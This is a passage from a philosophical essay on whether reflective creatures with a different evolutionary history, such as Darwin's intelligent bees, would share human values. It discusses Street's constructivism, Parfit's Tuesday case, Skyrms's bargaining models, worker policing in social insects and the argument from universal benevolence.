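Her main target is Korsgaard, whose argument starts from practical identities. These are descriptions under which a person values herself and finds her actions worth doing, such as mother, doctor or worker in this hive. They help a reflective creature decide whether an impulse is a reason to act. She can give up any one of them, but if she gave up all of them, she would have no reasons and could not act. She needs them because she is reflective. Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her humanity, and argues that the creature must value it to value anything else.

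Street asks what "must" means here. It could mean that every agent has a reason to value her humanity, whatever else she values. But constructivists deny that any truth about reasons is independent of agents' values. Or it could mean that a creature who did not value her humanity would not count as an agent, just as someone with no children does not count as a parent. That might be true, but it gives nobody a reason to value anything, just as the definition of "parent" gives nobody a reason to have children.

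A Kantian can answer with an argument in the style of Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher who tried in *Reason and Morality* (1978) to derive rights from the needs of agents. Street accepts that people who have an end have a reason to take the necessary means to it. Being alive and having some freedom are necessary means to every end, whether it is drinking a glass of water, playing chess or raising a family. So every agent has a reason to want life and some freedom, whatever else she wants. This reason comes from her own standpoint, so the Kantian does not need a truth that is independent of it. It is also a reason for her, not just a fact about the word "agent".

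This seems to show that Street's choice between two meanings of "must" leaves something out. But the reasons it produces are rather limited, and they don't require a creature to think that its life matters in itself. The death-valuing organism has a reason to stay alive only until it has eaten the plant. A worker bee has a reason to stay alive and free only for as long as that serves the colony, which may not be long.

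The argument does even less to protect the drone. The bee needs her own life and freedom to pursue her ends, but she doesn't need his. Gewirth thought the argument covered others too, because if being an agent is enough to justify *my* claim to what I need, it must justify the same claim by every other agent. But the bee need not base any claim on being an agent. She may want to stay alive only because the colony needs workers, which gives her no reason to keep a drone alive.

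Carla Bagnoli, a Kantian who replied to the Humeans in 2019, doubts that Kantian and Humean constructivism are really rivals. She thinks the Kantian theory is meant to explain the authority of moral obligations, while Street talks more loosely about values. She objects that Street's version cannot make sense of ethical judgements that are supposed to have authority over everyone. Many people make such judgements, but Joyce agreed that moral judgements are supposed to have this authority and concluded that they are untrue. Bagnoli needs an argument that some of them do have it, and a worker bee who cares only about colonies is a hard case for any such argument.

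### Caligula

Philosophers have imagined a version of the notoriously cruel Roman emperor Caligula whose values are perfectly consistent and who knows all the facts, but who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces the example to a 1999 article by Gibbard about Korsgaard's lectures. The example is awkward for Korsgaard because this Caligula does not seem to be contradicting himself, and for Street because her theory implies that he is right about his reasons.

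Street accepts this implication. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics, and argues that they stop looking impossible or obviously irrational once someone describes them in detail. When people read a one-line description, they fill in the rest from human beings they know about. They picture a man who also has friends, wants to be admired and is frightened at night. His cruelty probably conflicts with some of the values such a man would have, so he is not ideally coherent. Making Caligula coherent means removing or rearranging most of what makes him recognisable, which leaves him more like an alien than a Roman.

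Her theory also lets everyone else condemn Caligula, since his reasons apply only to him and other people have excellent reasons to lock him up.

Describing Caligula in detail weakens the objection that he must be making some mistake, since people may feel sure of this because every cruel person they have heard of was making one. But the detail doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone could imagine Caligula in full detail and still think that his victims' pain gave him a reason to stop. Parfit thought something like this about pain in general. Street has to say that this person is relying on her own values, which Caligula does not share, and a realist will answer that this is no objection to them.

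Street has also used these characters against realists. A realist thinks that Caligula is coherent and well informed but hopeless at recognising what matters. Yet the realist's own values are just one of countless possible coherent sets. Street compares the realist to someone who holds one ticket in an enormous lottery and feels sure that it has won. The realist can reply that we know lottery tickets have equal chances because we know how lotteries work. Nobody has shown that every possible set of values is equally likely to be the true one, and a realist who thinks that agony is plainly bad will deny that they are.

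Darwin's bee falls somewhere between Caligula and an ordinary person. Her values are alien, but her history makes sense of them, so we have to imagine away far fewer of her traits to see her as coherent.

### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit had invented another eccentric to show that consistent preferences can still be irrational. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes his description. The man cares equally about pleasure and pain on every future day, except that he is indifferent to what he will feel on any future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no superstition about Tuesdays, and Parfit says only that "This indifference is a bare fact." Most readers conclude, as that essay does, that a fully rational person would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

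Street thinks Parfit's description leaves out what happens when Tuesday arrives. The man minds Tuesday's pain as much as anyone would once he is in it. On Monday he cheerfully books an agonising operation for the next day, but at midnight he is horrified and tries to cancel it. If he knows himself well, he might hide the telephone on Monday evening to stop himself from cancelling. It is almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week.

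Or perhaps he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays too. Street calls this character Indy, and supposes that an unusual evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle. On certain days, which happen to be Tuesdays, he feels pain but is calmly detached from it, like a monk walking on hot coals. On other days he looks ahead to those pains, or back at them, with the same calm. Indy doesn't seem irrational. If pain doesn't make him suffer on Tuesdays, it is sensible for him to schedule it for that day.

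Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replied that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. So his indifference depends on how the pain feels to him, not on what day he thinks it is, and nobody denies that how pain feels is a good thing to care about.

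Chappell thinks a proper test needs someone whose psychology is the same every day, and who doesn't care about Tuesday's pain simply because it is Tuesday's. He offers this choice, using a machine that can produce any experience:

1. On Tuesday, the machine makes the man suffer intensely. It also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, or does whatever else is needed to stop him from detaching himself from the pain.
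2. On Wednesday, the machine makes him suffer moderately.

Anyone who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the first. If Indy does, he no longer looks reasonable. If he chooses the second, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and only seemed not to because he normally doesn't suffer then.

Chappell is right that Indy is a different character from the one who seemed irrational. It is also hard to see how an evolutionary history could make Chappell's own character more intelligible. Natural selection might produce a creature whose feelings follow a seven-day rhythm, but it is unlikely to produce one that cares about the name on a calendar. Street can still say, as her theory requires, that such a person would be right about his reasons if he were ideally coherent. But she can no longer claim that every eccentric looks reasonable once he is described in detail.

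This matters less for the bee, who is more like Indy. She hates drones because they eat without working, and that does affect what she cares about most.

### Reasons for every social creature

Julia Driver thinks a Humean can give a better answer than Street's to the Caligula case. In her chapter of Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), she tries to show that some reasons apply to all social beings. She derives these reasons from the fact that social beings constantly evaluate themselves and one another.

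Her argument builds on Hume. Social creatures praise and blame, partly to regulate their own conduct and partly to influence other people's. Their positions differ and keep changing, so they could hardly discuss praise and blame if each spoke only from her own position. They need a shared standard, which Hume called the general point of view. People who take up this point of view set aside their own interests and quirks. In Hume's example, someone can admire the strength of an enemy city's walls while wishing them in ruins.

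Someone can therefore have a reason that doesn't match her desires. Samantha may not want to give to a famine charity and still correctly see that she has a reason to. Caligula wants to hurt people, but his desire would not win approval from the general point of view, so Driver concludes that he has no reason to act on it.

Bees are social, so her argument ought to cover them. The workers would certainly need a common standard to discuss one another's conduct. But if they all want colonies to survive and none feels anything for drones, they could approve of killing drones by that standard. One worker's reluctance to kill might even be a quirk that the standard corrects. The drones would object, but whether their objection counted would depend on how far the workers could sympathise with them. As in the illustration with three attitudes, a bee would become milder if she had some sympathy to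 begin with.

Driver recognizes that correcting for an individual's peculiarities does not correct for those of a whole species, and she suggests that the standard might have to be the response of some ideal social creature. But if that creature is sympathetic by definition, the argument assumes its conclusion. Driver takes this kind of circularity seriously and hopes to avoid it by starting only from natural facts about human beings, but Bagnoli thinks this makes the circularity worse.

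Driver also admits that her view does not apply to rational beings who are not social, and that some worry about relativism remains. She compares her position to the common view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine everything they do. It does not give people everything they wanted, but it may give them all they can reasonably expect. As a theory for humans, her view improves on letting each person's values stand alone, but it does much less to show that apes and insects would share any reasons.

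### Holding a value that could have been otherwise

Someone who accepts Street's theory knows that she might have valued quite different things, and would then have had different reasons. She may wonder whether she should hold her actual values less firmly.

If realism were true, she might have to, because the accident that gave her these values might have led her away from the truth. On Street's theory there is no independent truth to miss. And since she and the bee are talking about different reasons, Mogensen's worry about disagreement does not arise either.

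On Street's theory, the fact that a person values something only by accident gives her a reason to care less about it only if that follows from her own values. Sometimes it does. Smith was ready to give up his dislike of constant grinning, partly because he didn't think much of the dislike. But a father knows that if he and his wife had conceived a week later, they would have had a different child and loved that one, and hardly any father thinks this is a reason to love his daughter less. Nothing else he values implies that his love should depend on whether it could have gone to someone else.

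So contingency can undermine particular commitments, but only with the help of other commitments. A woman who cares about fairness may learn that she trusts people with her own accent because of where she grew up, and trust them less as a result. Her concern for fairness gives her a reason to do so, though it is as much an accident as her trust. She could never conclude that she should hold all of her values less firmly at once, because she would need one of those same values to support that conclusion.

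Driver adds that people often confuse what is contingent with what is arbitrary. Like Sobel, she uses ice cream as an example. Someone who likes vanilla has a good reason to choose it, even though she might not have liked it. Driver thinks that moral reasons can be contingent in a similar way, if they depend on something deeper and more widely shared than one person's tastes. According to Guardo, Street likewise thinks that people share reasons to the extent that they share a human nature.

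Driver also doubts that necessity would be as comforting as people expect. A mathematical statement can be true in every possible world without any unified explanation of why it is true. She imagines Bob, who thinks one day that he could have been a cow, begins to sympathize with cows and stops eating them. He then reads some philosophy and becomes convinced that he could not have been a cow. It would be very odd if he started eating beef again. In the same way, Driver says, people worry that they might have been "giant insects, or lizards" with quite different attachments and a different morality. Learning that this was impossible would not answer the question the thought had raised.

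The ice cream and cow examples may not reassure everyone. Some people oppose cruelty because they care about the victims, and Street's theory changes nothing about the victims. Others oppose it partly because they believe that cruelty is wrong for every rational being, bees included. They would lose that belief if they accepted the theory, because Street says that our relationship with morality is "more contingent than that". Their commitment might then weaken, and if it depended on the belief, Street could not tell them that they were making a mistake.

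Street's theory is less settled about people whose values are going to change. Suppose someone offers a woman a drug that would permanently make her feel about drones as the hive does. As with the drug that makes everyone approve of torture, she would make opposite judgments before and after taking it. Greif objects that Street's theory does not allow people to evaluate selves so different from their current ones. Street could answer that the woman can evaluate her future self by her current values, and that they give her every reason to refuse the drug. But by the same reasoning, a bee would have every reason to refuse a chance to become more like us.

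## How different would the starting attitudes be? Evidence from biology and game theory

Philosophers who argue about intelligent bees mostly stipulate what the bees would want. Biology and game theory offer some evidence on whether a species able to reflect would start with values so unlike ours. The evidence is indirect because humans are the only species known to state their values and argue about them.

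### What honeybees do

Darwin's remark about worker bees killing their brothers was close to the truth. According to *Oh, Brother, Where Art Thou?*, from the University of California's agriculture division, workers evict the drones once the honey-gathering season ends, since a drone's only function is mating. The drones sit at the hive entrance, cold and hungry, and try to get back in, but the workers attack them and they die.

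Queens also kill their rivals. When a colony divides, the old queen leaves with some of the workers, and the old nest raises several of her daughters as possible replacements. According to *Self Assessment in Insects*, the first daughter to emerge kills the others in their cells, and if several emerge together they usually grapple and sting until only one survives. These killings are between sisters, since the mother has already left, whereas Darwin wrote of mothers killing their daughters.

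Workers also destroy one another's eggs. A worker can't mate, but she has ovaries, and in bees an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so she could have sons. *Conflict resolution*, a University of Sussex page from biologist Francis Ratnieks's research group, reports that other workers kill 99% of worker-laid eggs, and that about 99.9% of workers never try to lay any. Any female larva could become a queen, but workers prevent most from doing so by giving them too little food.

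### The arithmetic of worker policing

Biologists call the egg-killing worker policing. To explain it they use a rule that W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s for when natural selection favours helping a relative:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is how closely the two are related. Human sisters have an r of 1/2. A gene that led a woman to have one fewer child so that her sister could have three more would tend to spread, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1.

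The same calculation applies when a worker bee can influence which of two eggs the colony raises. If both would be equally useful, selection favours workers who prefer the egg they are more closely related to. Relatedness is unusual in bees because a male has no father. He gets his single set of genes from his mother and passes the whole set to each of his daughters.

1. A worker gives a random half of her genes to a son, so her relatedness to him is 1/2.
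2. Her brother has none of her father's genes. Half of her own genes came from the queen, and each of those has an even chance of being in her brother too, so her relatedness to him is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
3. A full sister has the same father and therefore exactly the same genes from him. Her relatedness to a full sister is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Half-sisters have different fathers and share genes only through the queen, so for them it is 1/4.
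4. Each sister passes half of her genes to a son. The worker's relatedness to a full sister's son is 3/8, and to a half-sister's son 1/8.
5. Suppose the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers. About 1/n of a worker's sisters are then full sisters, and her average relatedness to her sisters' sons is (1/n)(3/8) + (1 − 1/n)(1/8), which simplifies to 1/8 + 1/(4n).

| Number of the queen's mates | Average relatedness to sisters' sons | Relatedness to brothers | Sons that selection favours raising |
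|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | Sisters' sons |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 3 | 0.208 | 0.25 | The queen's sons |
| 12 | 0.146 | 0.25 | The queen's sons |

Ratnieks developed this theory in 1988. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher tested it on honeybees, whose queens mate with 10 to 20 males. As the theory predicts, workers discriminated strongly against male eggs that other workers had laid. Only about one male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son.

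If moral attitudes followed genetic relatedness, a small change in mating habits would have large moral effects. Intelligent bees whose queens mated once might think it monstrous to eat a sister's baby, while an otherwise identical species whose queens mated twelve times might consider it a sacred duty.

But the arithmetic leaves out any further harm that egg-laying by workers does to the colony, and that harm may be large. Workers who fight over who gets to lay spend less time looking for food, and the colony can end up with more male brood than it can rear. Selection could then favor policing however many males the queen had mated with.

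*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared the two explanations in 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, using genetic data on who had produced the males. Relatedness didn't predict this. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to the queen's, so on relatedness alone they should have raised workers' sons. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. In the hornet *Vespa crabro*, workers police one another even though the queen mates only once. Hammond and Keller did not conclude that relatedness is irrelevant, and in one wasp, *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only where the queen has mated with several males. Another comparison of species, published by Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers in 2006, supported the relatedness theory.

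So we can't safely claim that mating habits alone determine whether workers kill their nephews. But the efficiency explanation doesn't make bees any more like humans. On either explanation, selection favours killing the young in some circumstances, which depend on how the species lives.

It is also hard to tell what attitude such selection would produce, because workers don't calculate relatedness. In the ant *Camponotus floridanus*, workers eat eggs laid by other workers, although workers hardly ever lay while a fertile queen is present. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that these ants may simply destroy any egg that doesn't match the ones they know. Honeybees could in principle favour full sisters over half-sisters when they raise new queens, since workers with different fathers have different chemical profiles. But *Strength surpasses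 relatedness* describes good evidence for such favouritism in social insects as rare and controversial.

An intelligent descendant of these insects might therefore start with a revulsion at strange-smelling eggs and no opinion about nephews. She would have less trouble giving up a revulsion she found puzzling than a conviction that nephews are bad for the colony.

### Dividing a cake

A species could also end up with different values because its history took a different turn, even if its way of life and everything else about it stayed the same. The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a simple model of this in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). His *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* sets out the mathematics.

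Two individuals have a cake to divide, and neither has any special claim to it. Each demands a share without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to more than the whole cake, neither gets anything. There are three types of player: modest ones always demand 1/3, fair ones 1/2 and greedy ones 2/3. If players pair up at random, and m and g are the proportions of modest and greedy players in the population, their average shares are:

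- modest: 1/3
- fair: 1/2 × (1 − g)
- greedy: 2/3 × m

Types become more common if they get more cake than average and rarer if they get less. This may happen because those with more cake have more offspring, or because others copy whoever is doing well, but in either case the model involves no reflection.

If everyone is fair, everyone gets half. A greedy newcomer gets nothing and a modest one gets only a third, so the population stays fair. But if half the population is modest and half is greedy, both types average 1/3, since a greedy player gets 2/3 from a modest player and nothing from another greedy one. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 only when it meets a modest player, so it averages 1/4 and soon dies out. This population is also stable, although its members average less than they would if they were all fair.

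In Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, the cake has ten slices and players can make any whole-number demand. The program started 100,000 populations from random mixtures of types and let each one run until it settled:

| Where the population settled | Number of populations |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
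| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

With finer or coarser slices, between 57% and 63% of populations ended up fair. The creatures and the rules were identical in every run, so whether a population became fair or divided into greedy and modest players depended only on its initial mixture.

Fair division does much better if players tend to meet their own type. Skyrms matched players with their own type a fifth of the time and at random otherwise, so a type making up 10% of the population would meet itself 28% of the time. In the three-type game, a mixture of modest and greedy players can then balance at five modest players to every three greedy ones, with both types still averaging 1/3. But a fair newcomer averages 0.35, so fair players spread. Every population that includes some fair players eventually becomes entirely fair.

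Living near one another has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms also simulated populations of 10,000 players on a grid, where each player played with the eight around it and then copied the most successful of them. Over 99.5% of these populations became fair, in about 16 generations on average. Alexander and Skyrms explain this by looking at the edge of a patch of fair players. A greedy player there who demands six slices earns at most 30 slices from his eight neighbours, because he gets nothing from the three who are fair. The fair players facing him earn 35 and those behind them earn 40, so the patch keeps growing.

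How much this explains depends on whether players tend to meet others who use the same strategy. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced Skyrms's results with their own model but questioned that assumption. Greedy players, for example, do best by finding modest ones and would gain by avoiding each other. D'Arms and colleagues also doubted that a tendency to demand half of a cake has much to do with a concept of justice. Wagner (2012), however, found in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* that fair division becomes more likely if players first have to cooperate to produce what they divide, as hunters do.

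These models give some support to both sides. Equal division is the most likely outcome in most of them, so species that evolved separately might well both favor it. But it is a solution for individuals with equal power who each want the whole resource for themselves. Two worker bees that want only to feed the colony have nothing to bargain about, and drones have no power to bargain when the workers expel them in autumn. The models are therefore most informative about species whose social lives already resemble ours.

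### Problems that every society has to solve

The best argument for expecting some overlap is that the members of any social species need to cooperate and to deal with cheats. *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* (2025), a review of social life across the animal kingdom, treats the policing of conflict as one of the recurring features. Ants, bees and wasps do this through aggression, by destroying eggs and by inhibiting other workers from laying them. In other social animals, dominant individuals or specialised members of the group often do the policing.

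In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) base a moderate form of realism on this idea. They argue that moral facts are facts about which practices support stable cooperation, and that human moral thinking evolved partly to track those facts. People need a good reputation so that others will choose them as partners, and the most reliable way to get one is usually to deserve it. Once human groups became complicated, people could no longer settle every question of property or family duty case by case, so they came to rely on shared expectations that became norms.

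On this view, it would be no surprise if aliens kept promises. But Sterelny and Fraser think that which norms work best depends on a group's size, how varied its members are and how they live. If we extended their theory to a hive, the facts about cooperation might favour throwing out the drones. The drones get a very poor deal, and Sterelny and Fraser do require that the benefits of cooperation be appropriately distributed. But they connect this requirement with keeping cooperation stable, and the drones can do little to disrupt it.

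Powell (2020), a philosopher of biology, asks in *Contingency and Convergence* how far evolution would repeat itself. The book partly defends the radical contingency thesis, that complex life could easily have turned out quite differently, but argues that some kinds of cognition may be an exception. In a description of the project for the John Templeton Foundation, Powell objects that people who use convergent evolution against the thesis often fail to distinguish it from parallelism, in which related lineages evolve the same trait because they inherited the same developmental machinery. Parallelism shows little about what would happen in a lineage without that machinery.

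The distinction is useful for values too. Chimpanzees tend to help those who have groomed them, and humans tend to return favours, but both may have inherited this from a common ancestor, so the resemblance is weak evidence that reciprocity would evolve anywhere. Apes and bees last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and that ancestor had neither kind of society. If both lineages evolved ways to punish cheats, that is much better evidence that social species in general will do so.

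Even then, similar behaviour need not involve similar attitudes. A worker insect that eats an illicit egg and a villager who reports a thief both enforce a rule in some sense, but the villager may be indignant while the insect may only have noticed an odd smell. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, point out that animals use information in quite complicated ways, and that comparative psychologists have to ask whether simple mechanisms are enough to explain this.

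### Sixty human societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether people in every culture consider cooperation morally good. They predicted that this would be true of seven kinds of behaviour that game theory and biology identify as ways to cooperate or settle conflicts: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

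To test this, they used ethnographic records of 60 societies, which earlier researchers had selected to represent all regions of the world. Each record included the work of at least one trained ethnographer who had stayed for over a year and knew the language. They searched these records for moral matters and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the authors read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Someone who didn't know the hypothesis then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that those two had found relevant, and the three of them resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

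The behaviour was considered good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

This is impressive agreement, but the records for an average society among the 60 mentioned only 4.4 of the seven values. Fairness appeared in the fewest societies, and the coders agreed poorly about it at first, because the independent coder counted ordinary sharing as fairness and the authors didn't. The categories are also broad. Returning favours and taking revenge both count as reciprocity, so a society can confirm the prediction whether it forgives its enemies or takes revenge on them.

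All 60 societies belong to one species, so the agreement could have come from shared ancestry, from problems that any social species would face, or from both. We could separate these explanations only by studying another species with values. We can at least imagine testing a hive of honeybees that could talk to an ethnographer. The workers would praise hard work for the group, and courage when a bear attacked. They would probably disapprove of taking honey from the stores without permission. But the coders counted helping a brother as an example of helping one's family, and worker bees drive their brothers, the drones, out of the hive every autumn.

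Curry and colleagues can explain this because their theory allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Feeding a brother could be wrong for a bee because it endangers the colony. So the theory could be entirely correct about both species even if they disagreed about whether to let him die. They could agree that cooperation is good without agreeing on who gets to benefit from it and what those who benefit may have to give up.

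### Could an insect-like species learn to reflect?

Perhaps no species like this could think about its values. Wilson considered whether high intelligence requires a mammal-like social life, but he doubted that it does.

Sterelny and Fraser's account of reputation gives one reason to think that it does. Humans gain from judging one another's characters because they can choose whom to work with, and from examining their own conduct because others are judging it. A worker bee is born into her team and can't leave for a better one, so selection would favor this sort of thinking less in her. A colony can also solve difficult problems by combining the responses of thousands of fairly simple individuals, so a clever worker might use more resources than her cleverness is worth.

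But members of a hive also have conflicting interests. Workers could gain by laying eggs, and other workers gain by stopping them. Larvae would do better as queens than as workers, according to the University of Sussex page, but workers keep them from becoming queens by controlling their food. In a more intelligent species, such conflicts could favor individuals who were good at detecting cheats or inventing excuses.

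Language might come more easily to close relatives than to rivals, because relatives have less reason to deceive each other. In another of Skyrms's models, individuals exchange signals and both benefit if they understand each other. As long as some of the population starts out using the signals properly, everyone ends up doing so. Skyrms called the emergence of meaning in such games "a moral certainty". Using signals requires much less than asking whether one's instincts are good, but nothing here suggests that insect-like societies would find the first steps toward language harder than ape-like ones would.

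Some mammals also live rather like social insects. Naked mole-rats form colonies where usually one queen breeds and most of the others work. A mammalian body and brain are therefore compatible with a hive's division of labour, though naked mole-rats are not especially clever.

Another possible obstacle is a lack of cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what the last one learned. Powell's book argues that fairly complex minds may be common in the universe, but that the abilities behind cumulative culture depended on accidents and are probably rare. Human reflection relies heavily on such culture, since hardly anyone works out moral philosophy from scratch. If Powell is right, few intelligent species may get far with reflection. Reflective bees would then be unlikely, but no more so than reflective octopuses or elephants. Humans are the only known case, so nobody can say which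 features of human social life were necessary for reflection and which only happened to come with it.

### How much of a starting attitude is fixed?

Humans clearly don't have one fixed set of starting attitudes, although the comparison so far has treated each species as if it had one. Skyrms says in a Tanner lecture that some species may solve cooperation problems by genetic evolution and others by cultural evolution, and that people can try to change the social contract they inherited.

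The political philosopher Allen Buchanan and Powell discussed changes of this kind in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that evolution gave humans a flexible moral capacity that responds to conditions, especially early in life. Where people face signs of threat from outsiders, such as infectious disease, violence or competition for scarce food, they tend to develop moralities that exclude strangers. Where life is safer and richer, they can develop moralities that include foreigners and even animals. Buchanan and Powell use this to explain how a species with a long history of tribalism could produce movements such as the abolition of slavery.

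If they are right, a human S is a range of possible starting attitudes, and Darwin's contrast between the human and the bee is too simple. A human who grew up during a famine among hostile neighbours might start with attitudes closer to the bee's than to those of a comfortable philosopher. Some of the differences that people attribute to evolution could be differences of circumstance, and if the bee were flexible too, its range might overlap with ours.

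But evolution also influences what a species is flexible about, and what it responds to. Honeybees, for example, tolerate drones while there is plenty of nectar and throw them out when it stops. An intelligent bee with the same tendency, living where flowers bloomed all year, might never expel a drone. She could seem as kind as any human to someone who met her there, but she might still have no objection to her brother's death if the flowers failed.

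## Would reflection remove the differences? Arguments for convergence since 2006

A bee who saw nothing wrong with her brother's death might come to object to it if she thought about it for long enough. Several philosophers who replied to Street believe that any creature able to reason well can discover certain values, whatever its ancestors were like. Most of them were defending realism and said little about bees. But if they are right about how humans know that suffering is bad, or that everyone's good matters equally, a reflective bee could come to know these things too.

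### Benevolence as a by-product of reasoning

In 2012, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that one moral principle escapes Street's argument, because natural selection can't explain why anyone believes it. Davies (2015) sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. From what Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's.
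2. A rational being should aim at what is good in general, and not only at some part of it.
3. So each of us should care about anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or less certain. This is the principle of universal benevolence.
4. A creature that acted on this principle would not favour itself or its relatives, so it would tend to leave fewer descendants. Natural selection would not have favoured the belief.
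5. Natural selection did favour the ability to reason, because reasoning helps with problems of survival. A creature with that ability can also discover things that are no use to it, such as Fermat's last theorem.
6. The best explanation of the belief is therefore that people reasoned their way to a truth.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept Street's case against most other moral beliefs and also use it against egoism, the view that each person has reason to pursue only their own good. Sidgwick had found egoism and universal benevolence equally rational. De Lazari-Radek and Singer choose benevolence because natural selection easily explains why people put themselves first.

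In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses the title of their paper, Crisp (2025) connects the argument with Darwin's bees. Sidgwick replied to Darwin that the bees might cast doubt on common-sense rules but not on an abstract principle like this one. Crisp explains that if the principle is true and reason alone can show it, rational beings should converge on it. A bee who could prove Fermat's last theorem could also see that a drone's good counts as much as a worker's.

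Street had already considered this kind of reply in 2006. She agreed that some abilities are by-products, such as the ability to do astrophysics, which didn't help our ancestors reproduce. But astrophysics extends a more basic ability to notice and model physical objects, which did help them. If the capacity behind moral knowledge likewise included a basic grasp of independent truths about value, the realist would have to explain how natural selection produced that grasp, and would be back with the tracking account. If the capacity had nothing to do with such truths, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that it revealed them. Street thinks that grasping these truths would take a highly specialised ability, and that such an ability, like the human eye, wouldn't arise as a by-product of selection for something else.

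De Lazari-Radek and Singer would answer that the ability is not specialised. Evolution could more easily produce a general power of reasoning than one that worked only on useful subjects. This explains well why people think about useless subjects, but it doesn't show that they get the right answers about value. As *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) points out, if the belief in benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, that already explains why people hold it, and we don't need to add that it is true. Davies also notes that people don't reason their way to steps 1 and 2 from anything else, but are supposed just to see that they are true.

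This objection is more serious for realism than for convergence. If good reasoning led every creature to universal benevolence, apes and bees would agree whether or not there was an independent truth for them to find. An anti-realist who ties value to reflection could then say that benevolence was valuable for both. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would have reached much the same conclusion as a Kantian constructivist by a different argument.

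But they would have to show that reasoning leads there without help from human feelings. In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) describe a rival explanation, on which people reach utilitarianism by extending ordinary moral beliefs that do have an evolutionary explanation. A bee who extended her concern for her colony in this way would end up caring about every colony but not about each individual bee, like the bee-like agent with three attitudes.

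### A bee who accepts the axioms

Davies finds step 1 ambiguous. Everyone's good might be equally important because it all matters, or because none of it does. He thinks it more plausible that the universe is indifferent to everyone.

A reflective worker could read the step in this second way. She thinks her own good is no more important than a drone's, because both matter only as means to the survival of colonies. She also aims at what is good in general, since she cares about every colony, not only her own. So she accepts steps 1 and 2 and goes on killing drones. To rule this out, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need the further premise that each individual's good is part of the general good. Davies argues that they can't simply call this premise self-evident, and that their independent case for it assumes the sort of realism that Street's dilemma threatens.

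Their case against egoism also depends on the species. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016), a reply to critics, says that pursuing one's own interests normally increases one's reproductive fitness, while impartial benevolence towards strangers normally reduces it. That is plausible for humans, but a sterile worker who looked after herself at the colony's expense would help fewer copies of her genes to survive, so natural selection would not favour egoism in her. If she concluded that she should live for herself, she could argue, as they do about benevolence, that she must have grasped a truth by reasoning.

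She would then have equally good grounds for egoism and benevolence, which was Sidgwick's problem. Singer and de Lazari-Radek could point out that, of the two, only benevolence lacks an evolutionary explanation in both species. This would be a reason to prefer it if beliefs with no evolutionary explanation were usually true, but a creature can also acquire a belief of no evolutionary use by mistake.

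De Lazari-Radek and Singer require that the principle lack an evolutionary explanation, that it seem self-evident after careful reflection, and that other careful thinkers agree independently. As evidence of agreement, they cite Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base beneficence on people's roles and on reciprocity, which is far from strict impartiality. He also suspects that most rational people would reject Sidgwick's claim that it is "certainly not" self-evident that we owe more to our own children. All of these thinkers were human, so even perfect agreement among them would be weak evidence about creatures with a different evolutionary past, such as bees. Singer and de Lazari-Radek now call their argument against egoism persuasive but not decisive.

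Crisp himself is confident of the weaker claim that there is some reason to produce more happiness if everything else is equal. He imagines two acts that involve the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to prefer the one that produces more. He also imagines visiting two planets, one whose inhabitants are willing to waste value for no reason and another whose inhabitants willingly sacrifice their own good for others. He would doubt the rationality of the wasteful inhabitants more.

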